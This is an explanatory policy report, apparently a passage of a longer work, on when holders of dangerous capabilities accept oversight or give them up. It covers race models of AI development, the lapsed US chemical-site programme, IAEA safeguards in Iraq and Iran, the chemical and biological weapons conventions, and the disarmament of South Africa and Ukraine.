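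To win over all five holders by raising the flat payment, the authority would have to offer each more than 100, or over 500 in total, for capabilities together worth 300 to them. The higher payment would also give other people a reason to acquire the capability in order to sell it.

Compulsory oversight leads more holders to surrender their capability for the same benefit. If C is 20 and concealment lowers the expected payoff by 45, a holder that keeps its capability gets V − 20, so a benefit of 50 is now enough for every holder that values its capability below 70. Three of the five surrender, and the other two do better by declaring than by hiding. States deciding whether to disarm face a similar calculation, in which S includes security guarantees and relief from sanctions.

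### When there is a rival

A holder may also want a capability because someone else might get it. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to restrain themselves or build, with one of the following sets of payoffs:

| What the rivals do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one builds | 4 for the builder, 0 for the other | 2 for the builder, 0 for the other |
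| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each rival does better by building whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. In the assurance game, each rival wants to build only if it expects the other to, so either mutual restraint or mutual building can last, depending on what each expects of the other.

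The only difference is what a lone builder gets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, the lone builder's payoff of 4 is too high. But both sides have to believe this, because a government that still expects 4 will build anyway.

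Verification can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose rivals agree to restrain themselves and inspectors catch a lone builder with probability p. If the penalty is 5, the builder's expected payoff is 4 − 5p, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once p exceeds 0.2. Even without a formal penalty, the other side can respond by building too. If it does so in time to erase the lead, a cheat who is caught receives 1 instead of 4, so the expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 3p, which falls below 3 once p exceeds 1/3. If the inspector reports the breach only after the lead has become decisive, the report doesn't lower that payoff.

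In an assurance game, verification also helps by making each side more confident in the other. If a rival restrains itself with probability b, restraint is worth 3b and building is worth 1 + b, so restraint is better only when b is above one half. Early warning lowers that threshold to one third if it raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The data did not support the planned comparison between risk levels, or a role for participants' own attitudes to risk. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling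 behind. Players who react to each other may be open to assurance, although participants in an experiment have far less at stake than a government or a company.

### How much should rivals know about each other?

Real rivals can also cut corners to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

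Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

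Armstrong and colleagues repeat the analysis for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

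In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

This result weakens the case for using inspectors to make restraint possible, but a later model points the other way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of disaster. They find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no agreement to check. They use their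 information to decide how hard to race, and cannot use it to confirm that a rival has slowed down. Inspectors could report whether each holder is within the agreed limit without revealing how close it is to its rivals.

Rivals can also reduce enmity, e, directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a clause under which the winner shares its windfall. A team that expects a share has less to fear from losing. In the table, halving enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when all capabilities are public.

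A holder's willingness to be careful also depends on how much of the harm from a disaster would fall on it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster, but a disaster harms only the developer responsible, so each has its own reason to be careful. When a disaster would harm everybody, a developer bears only part of the damage it risks, and outside pressure has to supply the rest of the incentive.

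### A test case in American chemical plants

From 2007 to 2023, the United States ran a capability-threshold regime for chemicals called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how it worked. The Department of Homeland Security listed more than 300 chemicals that terrorists could release, steal or sabotage, with threshold quantities and concentrations. A site that held or planned to hold a listed chemical at those levels had to report it. The department used these reports to identify high-risk sites, which had to write security plans that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, background checks and computer security. Inspectors then visited, usually every two years.

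The quantities were only a first filter. By June 2023 more than 45,000 sites had reported, and the programme covered 3,242 of them, about 7%. These final official figures come from *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*, published by CISA, which ran the programme.

The rules for counting a chemical towards a threshold depended on the chemical and on the feared misuse. NMFRC, a resource site for the metal-finishing industry, told firms they could leave out propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less. Potassium cyanide counted only if a site shipped it under rules that required hazard placards, so most metal finishers would not have to report theirs.

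In the model's terms, C was the cost of security plans and inspections, which a site could avoid by giving up enough of the chemical. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Program* (2013), the department's Rand Beers testified that 3,000 sites had eliminated, reduced or modified their holdings and were no longer high-risk. The department had approved only 52 security plans by then, so most of these sites acted before they had borne the full cost of oversight, presumably because they expected it to come.

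*Securing Our Nation's Chemical Facilities* (Wilson, 2019), testimony for an alliance of unions and environmental groups, lists how sites reduced their holdings. Some switched to a less hazardous chemical or a weaker concentration, some kept less in stock, and some moved chemicals from several sites to one or two.

### What the reductions prove

The figure of 3,000 is good evidence that holders respond to thresholds, but much weaker evidence about risk. Replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one removes a danger, but moving the contents of five sites to one leaves the same quantity in a more attractive target. A site that orders smaller batches to stay just below a threshold may need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the road. The selection effect probably applied too, since sites that could easily do without a chemical had the least reason to keep it.

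It is also unclear how many sites would have changed their processes without the programme, because nobody compared them with similar unregulated sites. By 2019 there were half as many high-risk sites as in 2007, according to the chairman at the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing *Securing Our Nation's Chemical Facilities* (2019). But CISA lists sale and closure among the usual reasons why a site lost its high-risk status. The department had also rescored nearly 30,000 sites with a corrected method, so the count could change even if the sites held the same chemicals.

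Leaving the programme was also reversible. Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* describes sites entering and leaving as their holdings rose and fell.

Better measurement might have settled some of this. In 2018 GAO found that the department's performance measure did not capture how much less vulnerable a site became once inspectors had verified its security measures.

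Declaring a chemical also did not guarantee compliance. An auditor told the House Committee on Homeland Security that nearly half of the 83 sites inspected by 2015 were not fully following their own approved plans. The department also struggled to find sites that had never reported. It had no complete list of places that held dangerous chemicals, and in the 2018 fiscal year it identified about 697 places that might hold them by comparing its records with those of other agencies. Some of their owners may not have known the rules, which the model of deliberate concealment does not account for.

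### After the programme lapsed

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Axios (2023) reported that the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate.

Many of the regulated companies wanted it back. That September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the main business lobby, urged the Senate to pass the renewal. The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* reports a survey of chemical companies in which 92% said that inspections had helped them design or improve their security plans. The survey is hardly neutral, because the council is an industry lobby that was campaigning for renewal and its members had already paid for much of the required security. But it suggests that an authority can lower C by giving holders something they value, which the simple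 model does not show.

The best example is staff vetting, since only the government can check names against its terrorist watchlist, and 56% of the surveyed companies had no adequate alternative. The programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, according to the department's response to GAO. It cost the agency about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match. Nobody knows whether any of the 13 planned an attack. Company representatives also told GAO that they used to discuss weaknesses frankly with agency staff they knew, without fear of punishment.

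Once the authority expired, CISA could no longer demand reports, inspect sites or order repairs. It said it had found security gaps in more than a third of its inspections. A month after the lapse, CISA (2023) warned that its database of chemical holdings was already out of date and police and emergency services had lost access to current information.

A voluntary programme, ChemLock, offers advice and training, but the agency has cut most of its on-site assessments. The agency's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The mandatory programme was still lapsed in September 2026. GAO recommended that the agency find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily, but the department rejected the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns. The most careless sites would also be the least likely to join a voluntary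 scheme.

A site that gave up a chemical only to escape the programme now has a reason to buy it again, because there is no oversight to avoid and no penalty for failing to report it. Companies in the council's survey expected to consider changing their chemical inventories and security spending as the lapse went on. Nobody knows how many sites have restocked, because the duty to report ended with the programme. The agency told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors could readily review.

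## How well have inspections of weapons-usable materials worked?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has done this for longer than any comparable inspectorate, so its record is the best evidence on what mandatory oversight can achieve. Its inspectors track declared material well but have struggled to find what states hide, and they depend on governments to act on what they find.

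### Keeping the accounts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The routine has five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what arrives, leaves and remains, and the state passes them to the agency.
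3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors visit and compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample.
5. The agency's Director General reports the results to its Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the agency's statute requires it to tell the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

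The accounting resembles a bank statement. For each area of a plant, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 522 kg, then 8 kg is missing. In a store of sealed containers, any gap is suspicious, but a plant that processes material in bulk nearly always shows a gap, because instruments are imprecise and residue stays in the pipes.

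Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a false alarm only 5% of the time, σ can be at most 8/3.3, or about 2.4 kg. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year would have to measure the whole year's flow to within 0.03%. If it balances its accounts monthly, it need only measure each month's flow to within about 0.36%, but small losses spread over many months can still be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Accounting alone can't protect a large plant, so the agency also needs cameras, seals and frequent visits.

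Inspectors don't open every container. If a holder has emptied 5 containers out of 100, checking 10 at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 45 has about a 95% chance. But checking more containers costs the agency and the plant more.

### How much, and how soon?

The IAEA plans its inspections around two proxy thresholds. The first is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device. It allows for processing losses, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* cites the agency's warning not to confuse it with a critical mass. The second is detection time, which the agency defines as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery.

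| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

The detection goals roughly match the time a state would need to convert the material for use in a weapon. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes the agency's assumption that the state has already prepared everything else in secret. The assumption is cautious, but detection on the last day the goals allow could still come too late for anyone to respond. The agency accepts longer detection times in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

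States with very little nuclear material can ask for lighter treatment under a Small Quantities Protocol. The original 1970s version suspended most of the duties above for a state that had no nuclear plant and stayed under certain limits. One limit was 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is a significant quantity. The agency had no good way to check that a state was under the limits, because the protocol suspended both the opening inventory and routine inspections.

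In 2005 the Board revised the protocol. States that have or plan a nuclear plant no longer qualify, and states that still qualify must submit an inventory and admit inspectors on request. But the Board could not impose the new terms on states that already had the old ones. Saudi Arabia signed up to the old terms in June 2005, three months before the change, and did not ask to give them up until 2024, when it was already building a research reactor. Conversion has been slow elsewhere too. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) records that three working protocols were updated that year, 13 years after the reform.

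### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards soon afterwards. Inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. As was the practice then, they went only to the parts of the site that Iraq had declared. Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon, using other buildings at Tuwaitha and places the agency knew nothing about.

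The full programme came to light because Iraq lost the 1991 war over Kuwait, after which the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as one team photographed lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. Inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had planned to seize the safeguarded fuel to make a bomb. The war interrupted the plan, and the agency later accounted for the fuel. Safeguards had tracked the declared material but missed almost everything else in the programme.

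In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol as a remedy. A state that signs it, on top of its ordinary agreement, must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium, because a state that can empty a room in a day will find it much harder to remove every particle.

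Inspectors had already used such samples to catch a false declaration by North Korea in 1992, when the results indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments failed to find a lasting response in the 14 years between the detection and the test.

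The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. By about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with one in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, and said that funding had not kept up with demand for inspections. Many of the states that accept the most scrutiny probably have little to hide. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) observes that the vast majority of states pose no security risk to weapons treaties and never had stockpiles. A long list of clean annual results is therefore weaker evidence that inspection deters violations than it first appears. The few difficult states matter more. According to an IAEA Board resolution (2025), one of them, Iran, signed the protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021.

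### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had not properly answered questions since 2019 about undeclared material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. According to a November statement from the IAEA (2025), inspectors later returned to many undamaged sites. Iran has never readmitted them to the bombed sites, and inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026.

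The agency sent its newest report, dated 13 November 2026, to member states in confidence, but its findings are public. Tabnak published a Persian version, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), and Reuters covered the report in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* gives the missing quantities.

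| Question | What the agency could establish by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the fuel at the Bushehr power plant in order? | Inspectors checked it in September and October |
| Which other sites did the attacks damage? | Satellite images show hits on several sites, but no inspector has checked what survived |
| Where are 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%? | Unknown |
| Where are about 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium? | Unknown |
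| What is in the new enrichment plant at Isfahan? | Its contents, status and exact location are all unknown |
| Has Iran diverted any declared material? | The agency cannot rule it out, and has not shown that it happened |

Iran's 60% enriched uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, but by the date of the report it had been unable to track this stock for 17 months. The material probably survived the June 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but such images can't show how much material is inside.

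Iran had declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. A bombing campaign takes longer than a day to plan, so the declaration did not cause the attack. But other holders may still conclude that telling inspectors where a plant is can help an enemy target it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister has said the agency probably wants to visit the damaged plants to find out how well American weapons worked. In the earlier model, such fears add to C, the cost of accepting oversight.

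Governments disagree about whether the attacks on Iran excuse it from full inspections. In a joint statement published by the UK government (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that no technical or safety reason keeps inspectors out, and that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran, Russia and China answered in November that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against more, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The UN's nuclear agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has proposed that inspectors return in stages, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The four Western governments have the stronger legal argument, but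 it has not led Iran to reopen any plants to inspectors.

Enforcement has also been slow. The Board previously found Iran in breach in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council about five months later, according to MyJoyOnline. This time the referral took 15 months. The UK government (2026) told the Board that the step had been put off repeatedly to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. Russia and China, which can veto any new Security Council sanctions, cast two of the three votes against.

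The bombing in June 2025 was a much harsher form of enforcement. It destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. Inspectors had been in Iranian plants almost daily before then, but since the bombing nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where its most dangerous material is.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, verifies that members destroy the weapons they declare and monitors civilian industry so that nobody makes new ones.

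For the second job, the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Each schedule has thresholds for declaration and inspection.

| Group | Typical use | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Almost none outside research and defence | 100 g made at a laboratory | All declared sites |
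| **Schedule 2** | Limited industrial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level |
| **Schedule 3** | Large-scale industry | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| **Other organic chemicals** | Ordinary manufacturing | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes |

No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, whatever its purpose. The lists determine whom inspectors visit, but the ban itself covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. A state that invents an unlisted agent may therefore avoid routine inspection, but it would still be breaking the law.

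The Chemical Weapons Convention has an excellent record on declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of its weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent in total. Several of the largest holders gave up working weapons under inspection, and nothing comparable has happened under the nuclear treaty.

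Inspections have worked less well on undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration. Investigators later concluded that government forces had continued to use chemical weapons, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors search properly. In August 2026 they and the Syrian authorities destroyed 42 munitions from the old programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Members have since restored Syria's rights, but Britain says more remnants still await destruction.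 As in Iraq, inspectors got a full view only after the government that had hidden the weapons lost power or was defeated in a war.

The same statement accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both accusations. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017, six months before the attack in England, and Novichoks were not added to Schedule 1 until 2020.

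Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand a search of any site in that state at short notice. The accused state may shield unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state has used the procedure. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might find nothing, and could face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. Because the procedure goes unused, it adds little to a violator's fear of detection, though some states may have behaved better because it exists.

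Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, described the norm against chemical weapons as "bruised but intact" and the system for upholding it as severely divided. They also thought routine inspections needed updating to reflect changes in industry and research.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. States voluntarily exchange information each year, and a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Dunworth calls the convention a significant exception to the trend since 1945 of building compliance mechanisms into treaties. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

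Nuclear inspection methods are poorly suited to biology. A material balance assumes that the amount of material does not grow on its own, but bacteria multiply, so a missing vial can matter as much as a missing drum. Vaccine makers, universities and defence laboratories also use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare relevant plants and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some force, since weak inspections could give false reassurance. But the protocol would at least have made it riskier to hide a weapons programme in a declared plant, and a government would have had to explain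 any plant it left out of its declaration.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are discussing verification again. Compliance and verification is one of seven topics before a working group set up in 2022, which is due to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that the group had only five negotiating days left. The group had made progress on a body to review scientific advances, but members still disagreed about controls on the transfer of biological materials. Even if they fully agreed on the group's report, it would take years of work before laboratory inspections could begin.

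Russia says it wants a binding protocol with an effective verification system. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, repeated this in September 2026 while accusing other states of suspicious military biology abroad, according to Večernje novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, under rules that date from 1990. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked in October for a review of those rules. A review might modernise the only way to investigate an attack, or it might let governments that dislike its findings weaken it. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that states could also rely more on criminal law, which would apply to individuals but not to a government that protects them.

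### The least inspected holders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a nuclear device before 1967. It doesn't require any of them to admit IAEA inspectors. Each has made a "voluntary offer", under which it lists some civilian plants and the agency chooses a few to inspect. The state can also withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024 the agency concluded that material in the selected plants had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards", according to Nuclear Engineering International. No international inspector counts the five states' warheads under the treaty.

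Nuclear inspection rules put lighter duties on the countries that can do the most harm, which is the reverse of what a capability-threshold regime ought to do. A country with thousands of warheads may choose which power stations to open to inspectors, but one with a single research reactor must account for its fuel.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that safeguards exist to catch states that break a promise not to build weapons, which the five never made. Checking a French power station would reveal nothing about French warheads, and would take inspectors away from countries that might be building their first bomb. They also point out that no nuclear-armed government would have signed a treaty that disarmed it at once. In return for recognising the five, the other members got a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy, assurance about their neighbours and a pledge of negotiations on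 disarmament.

The bargain also seems to have limited the number of holders. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances, cost and American pressure also helped, so the treaty's own contribution is uncertain. But even a modest contribution is valuable, because the risk grows with the number of holders.

The objection is that limiting the number of holders does nothing about the danger from those who remain. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Wunderlich and colleagues regard that duty as just as important as the other members' duty not to acquire weapons, but they note that the treaty has nothing comparable to safeguards for checking whether the five fulfil it. Separate agreements between Washington and Moscow used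 to fill part of this gap. Inspections under the last of these, New START, ended in March 2020, and the agreement expired in February 2026.

The treaty is also harsher on members than on states that never joined. India, Israel and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and accept inspection only of particular plants and materials. When Iran accused the agency of double standards over Israel, Director General Rafael Grossi replied that Israel is not a party to the treaty, and that a double standard would mean treating two parties differently. He is right about his legal powers, but critics find it unfair that a state can avoid full safeguards by refusing to sign. Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the treaty, a step Grossi called a sovereign decision but an unwise one.

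The most developed proposal for narrowing the gap is a ban on making new plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Inspectors would then need access to enrichment and reprocessing plants in the nuclear-armed states, similar to the access they have in other countries. In 1995, governments agreed on a mandate for talks, but Pakistan has blocked the talks for most of the time since 2009 because a ban would leave India with the larger stock.

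## When have holders given up a dangerous capability, and did it last?

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It completed six bombs between 1979 and 1989, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and admitted in 1993 that it had built them. Other holders have given up less, such as inherited warheads, a programme that had not yet produced a weapon, or ships they could rebuild.

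### South Africa

According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, each South African bomb held an estimated 50 to 60 kg of highly enriched uranium and had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. The government did not plan to use the bombs in battle. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, describes a three-stage strategy. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or other powers about the bomb. If no help came, it would announce that it had the bomb or test one underground. South Africa never went past the first stage.

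The threat receded in the late 1980s as Cuban troops, who had numbered up to 50,000, began to leave Angola. Stumpf says the bombs then looked unnecessary and could even become a liability, while joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would help end South Africa's isolation. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered the bombs dismantled five months later. No other government paid South Africa to give up the bombs or promised it protection in return. Many observers have also suspected that the white minority government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the Black majority government that was likely to follow it.

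Stumpf thinks some of the outside pressure on South Africa backfired. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor that was already under international inspection, and it kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. He argues that this pushed the country towards the bomb and that the United States lost what little influence it had. But the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the decision to build a limited nuclear deterrent to 1974, so the 1976 cut-off may have hardened that decision but can't have caused it.

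South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its enriched uranium to inspectors without saying that most of it came from bombs, a fact the treaty did not require it to disclose. In the week before President de Klerk announced the weapons programme's existence in March 1993, officials destroyed most of its secret documents. He then invited inspectors to see everything that was left.

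IAEA inspectors had to work out whether South Africa had made more bomb material than it declared. They used thousands of operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium its enrichment plant could have produced, and found the declared amount consistent with the result. The calculation was difficult because, as Stumpf explains, more uranium-235 remained in over 270 cylinders of poorly measured waste than in the enriched product. A small percentage error in measuring the waste could have concealed a bomb's worth of material. The inspectors also matched identification numbers on surviving bomb parts to logbooks, although nobody had recorded how the first bomb's components were taken apart. They watched workers plug two underground test shafts with sand and concrete.

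Kelley (2023), a weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa's declarations about its weapons proved true as far as anyone could determine, and that the government granted every request for access. The two exceptions, agreed with the inspectors in advance, were that they could not investigate foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Even with this cooperation, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

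South Africa's surrender of its nuclear weapons has lasted 35 years, although the country could have reversed it more easily than most countries could build a first bomb. It kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, under inspection, for making medical isotopes. It also had chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, no international body verified that those programmes had ended.

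### Ukraine

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Once Held 1,900 Nuclear Warheads* (2025). It also had up to 4,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, and only the United States and Russia had larger nuclear arsenals.

Sources still disagree about whether Ukraine ever controlled this arsenal. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, accepts that the launch codes stayed in Moscow. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and gained full control within 12 to 18 months. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of the disarmament, agrees that Ukraine could have taken control with some effort. But she says in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*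 (2022) that the weapons would still have been a poor deterrent. The missiles had ranges of 10,000 km or more, which suited them to distant targets such as Vladivostok but not to most of Russia. Ukraine also had no plants for designing and making replacement warheads. These claims are compatible. Ukraine never had operational control, could probably have acquired it, and would then have needed much more time and money to build a lasting deterrent.

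Ukraine's surrender of its nuclear weapons was partly voluntary. In July 1990, before independence, its parliament declared that it wanted the country to become a non-nuclear state. The Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against nuclear technology, and politicians feared that keeping Soviet weapons would leave Ukraine tied to Moscow's military command. Public opinion later wavered. Euromaidan Press reports a 1993 poll in which 45.3% favoured nuclear status and 35% favoured disarmament, and says that parliament gave way to American threats of isolation and Russian threats to cut off oil and gas. Budjeryn says that only a few marginal figures in politics wanted to keep the weapons. In her view, Ukraine was mostly bargaining for fair compensation and for recognition that the weapons were its to give up.

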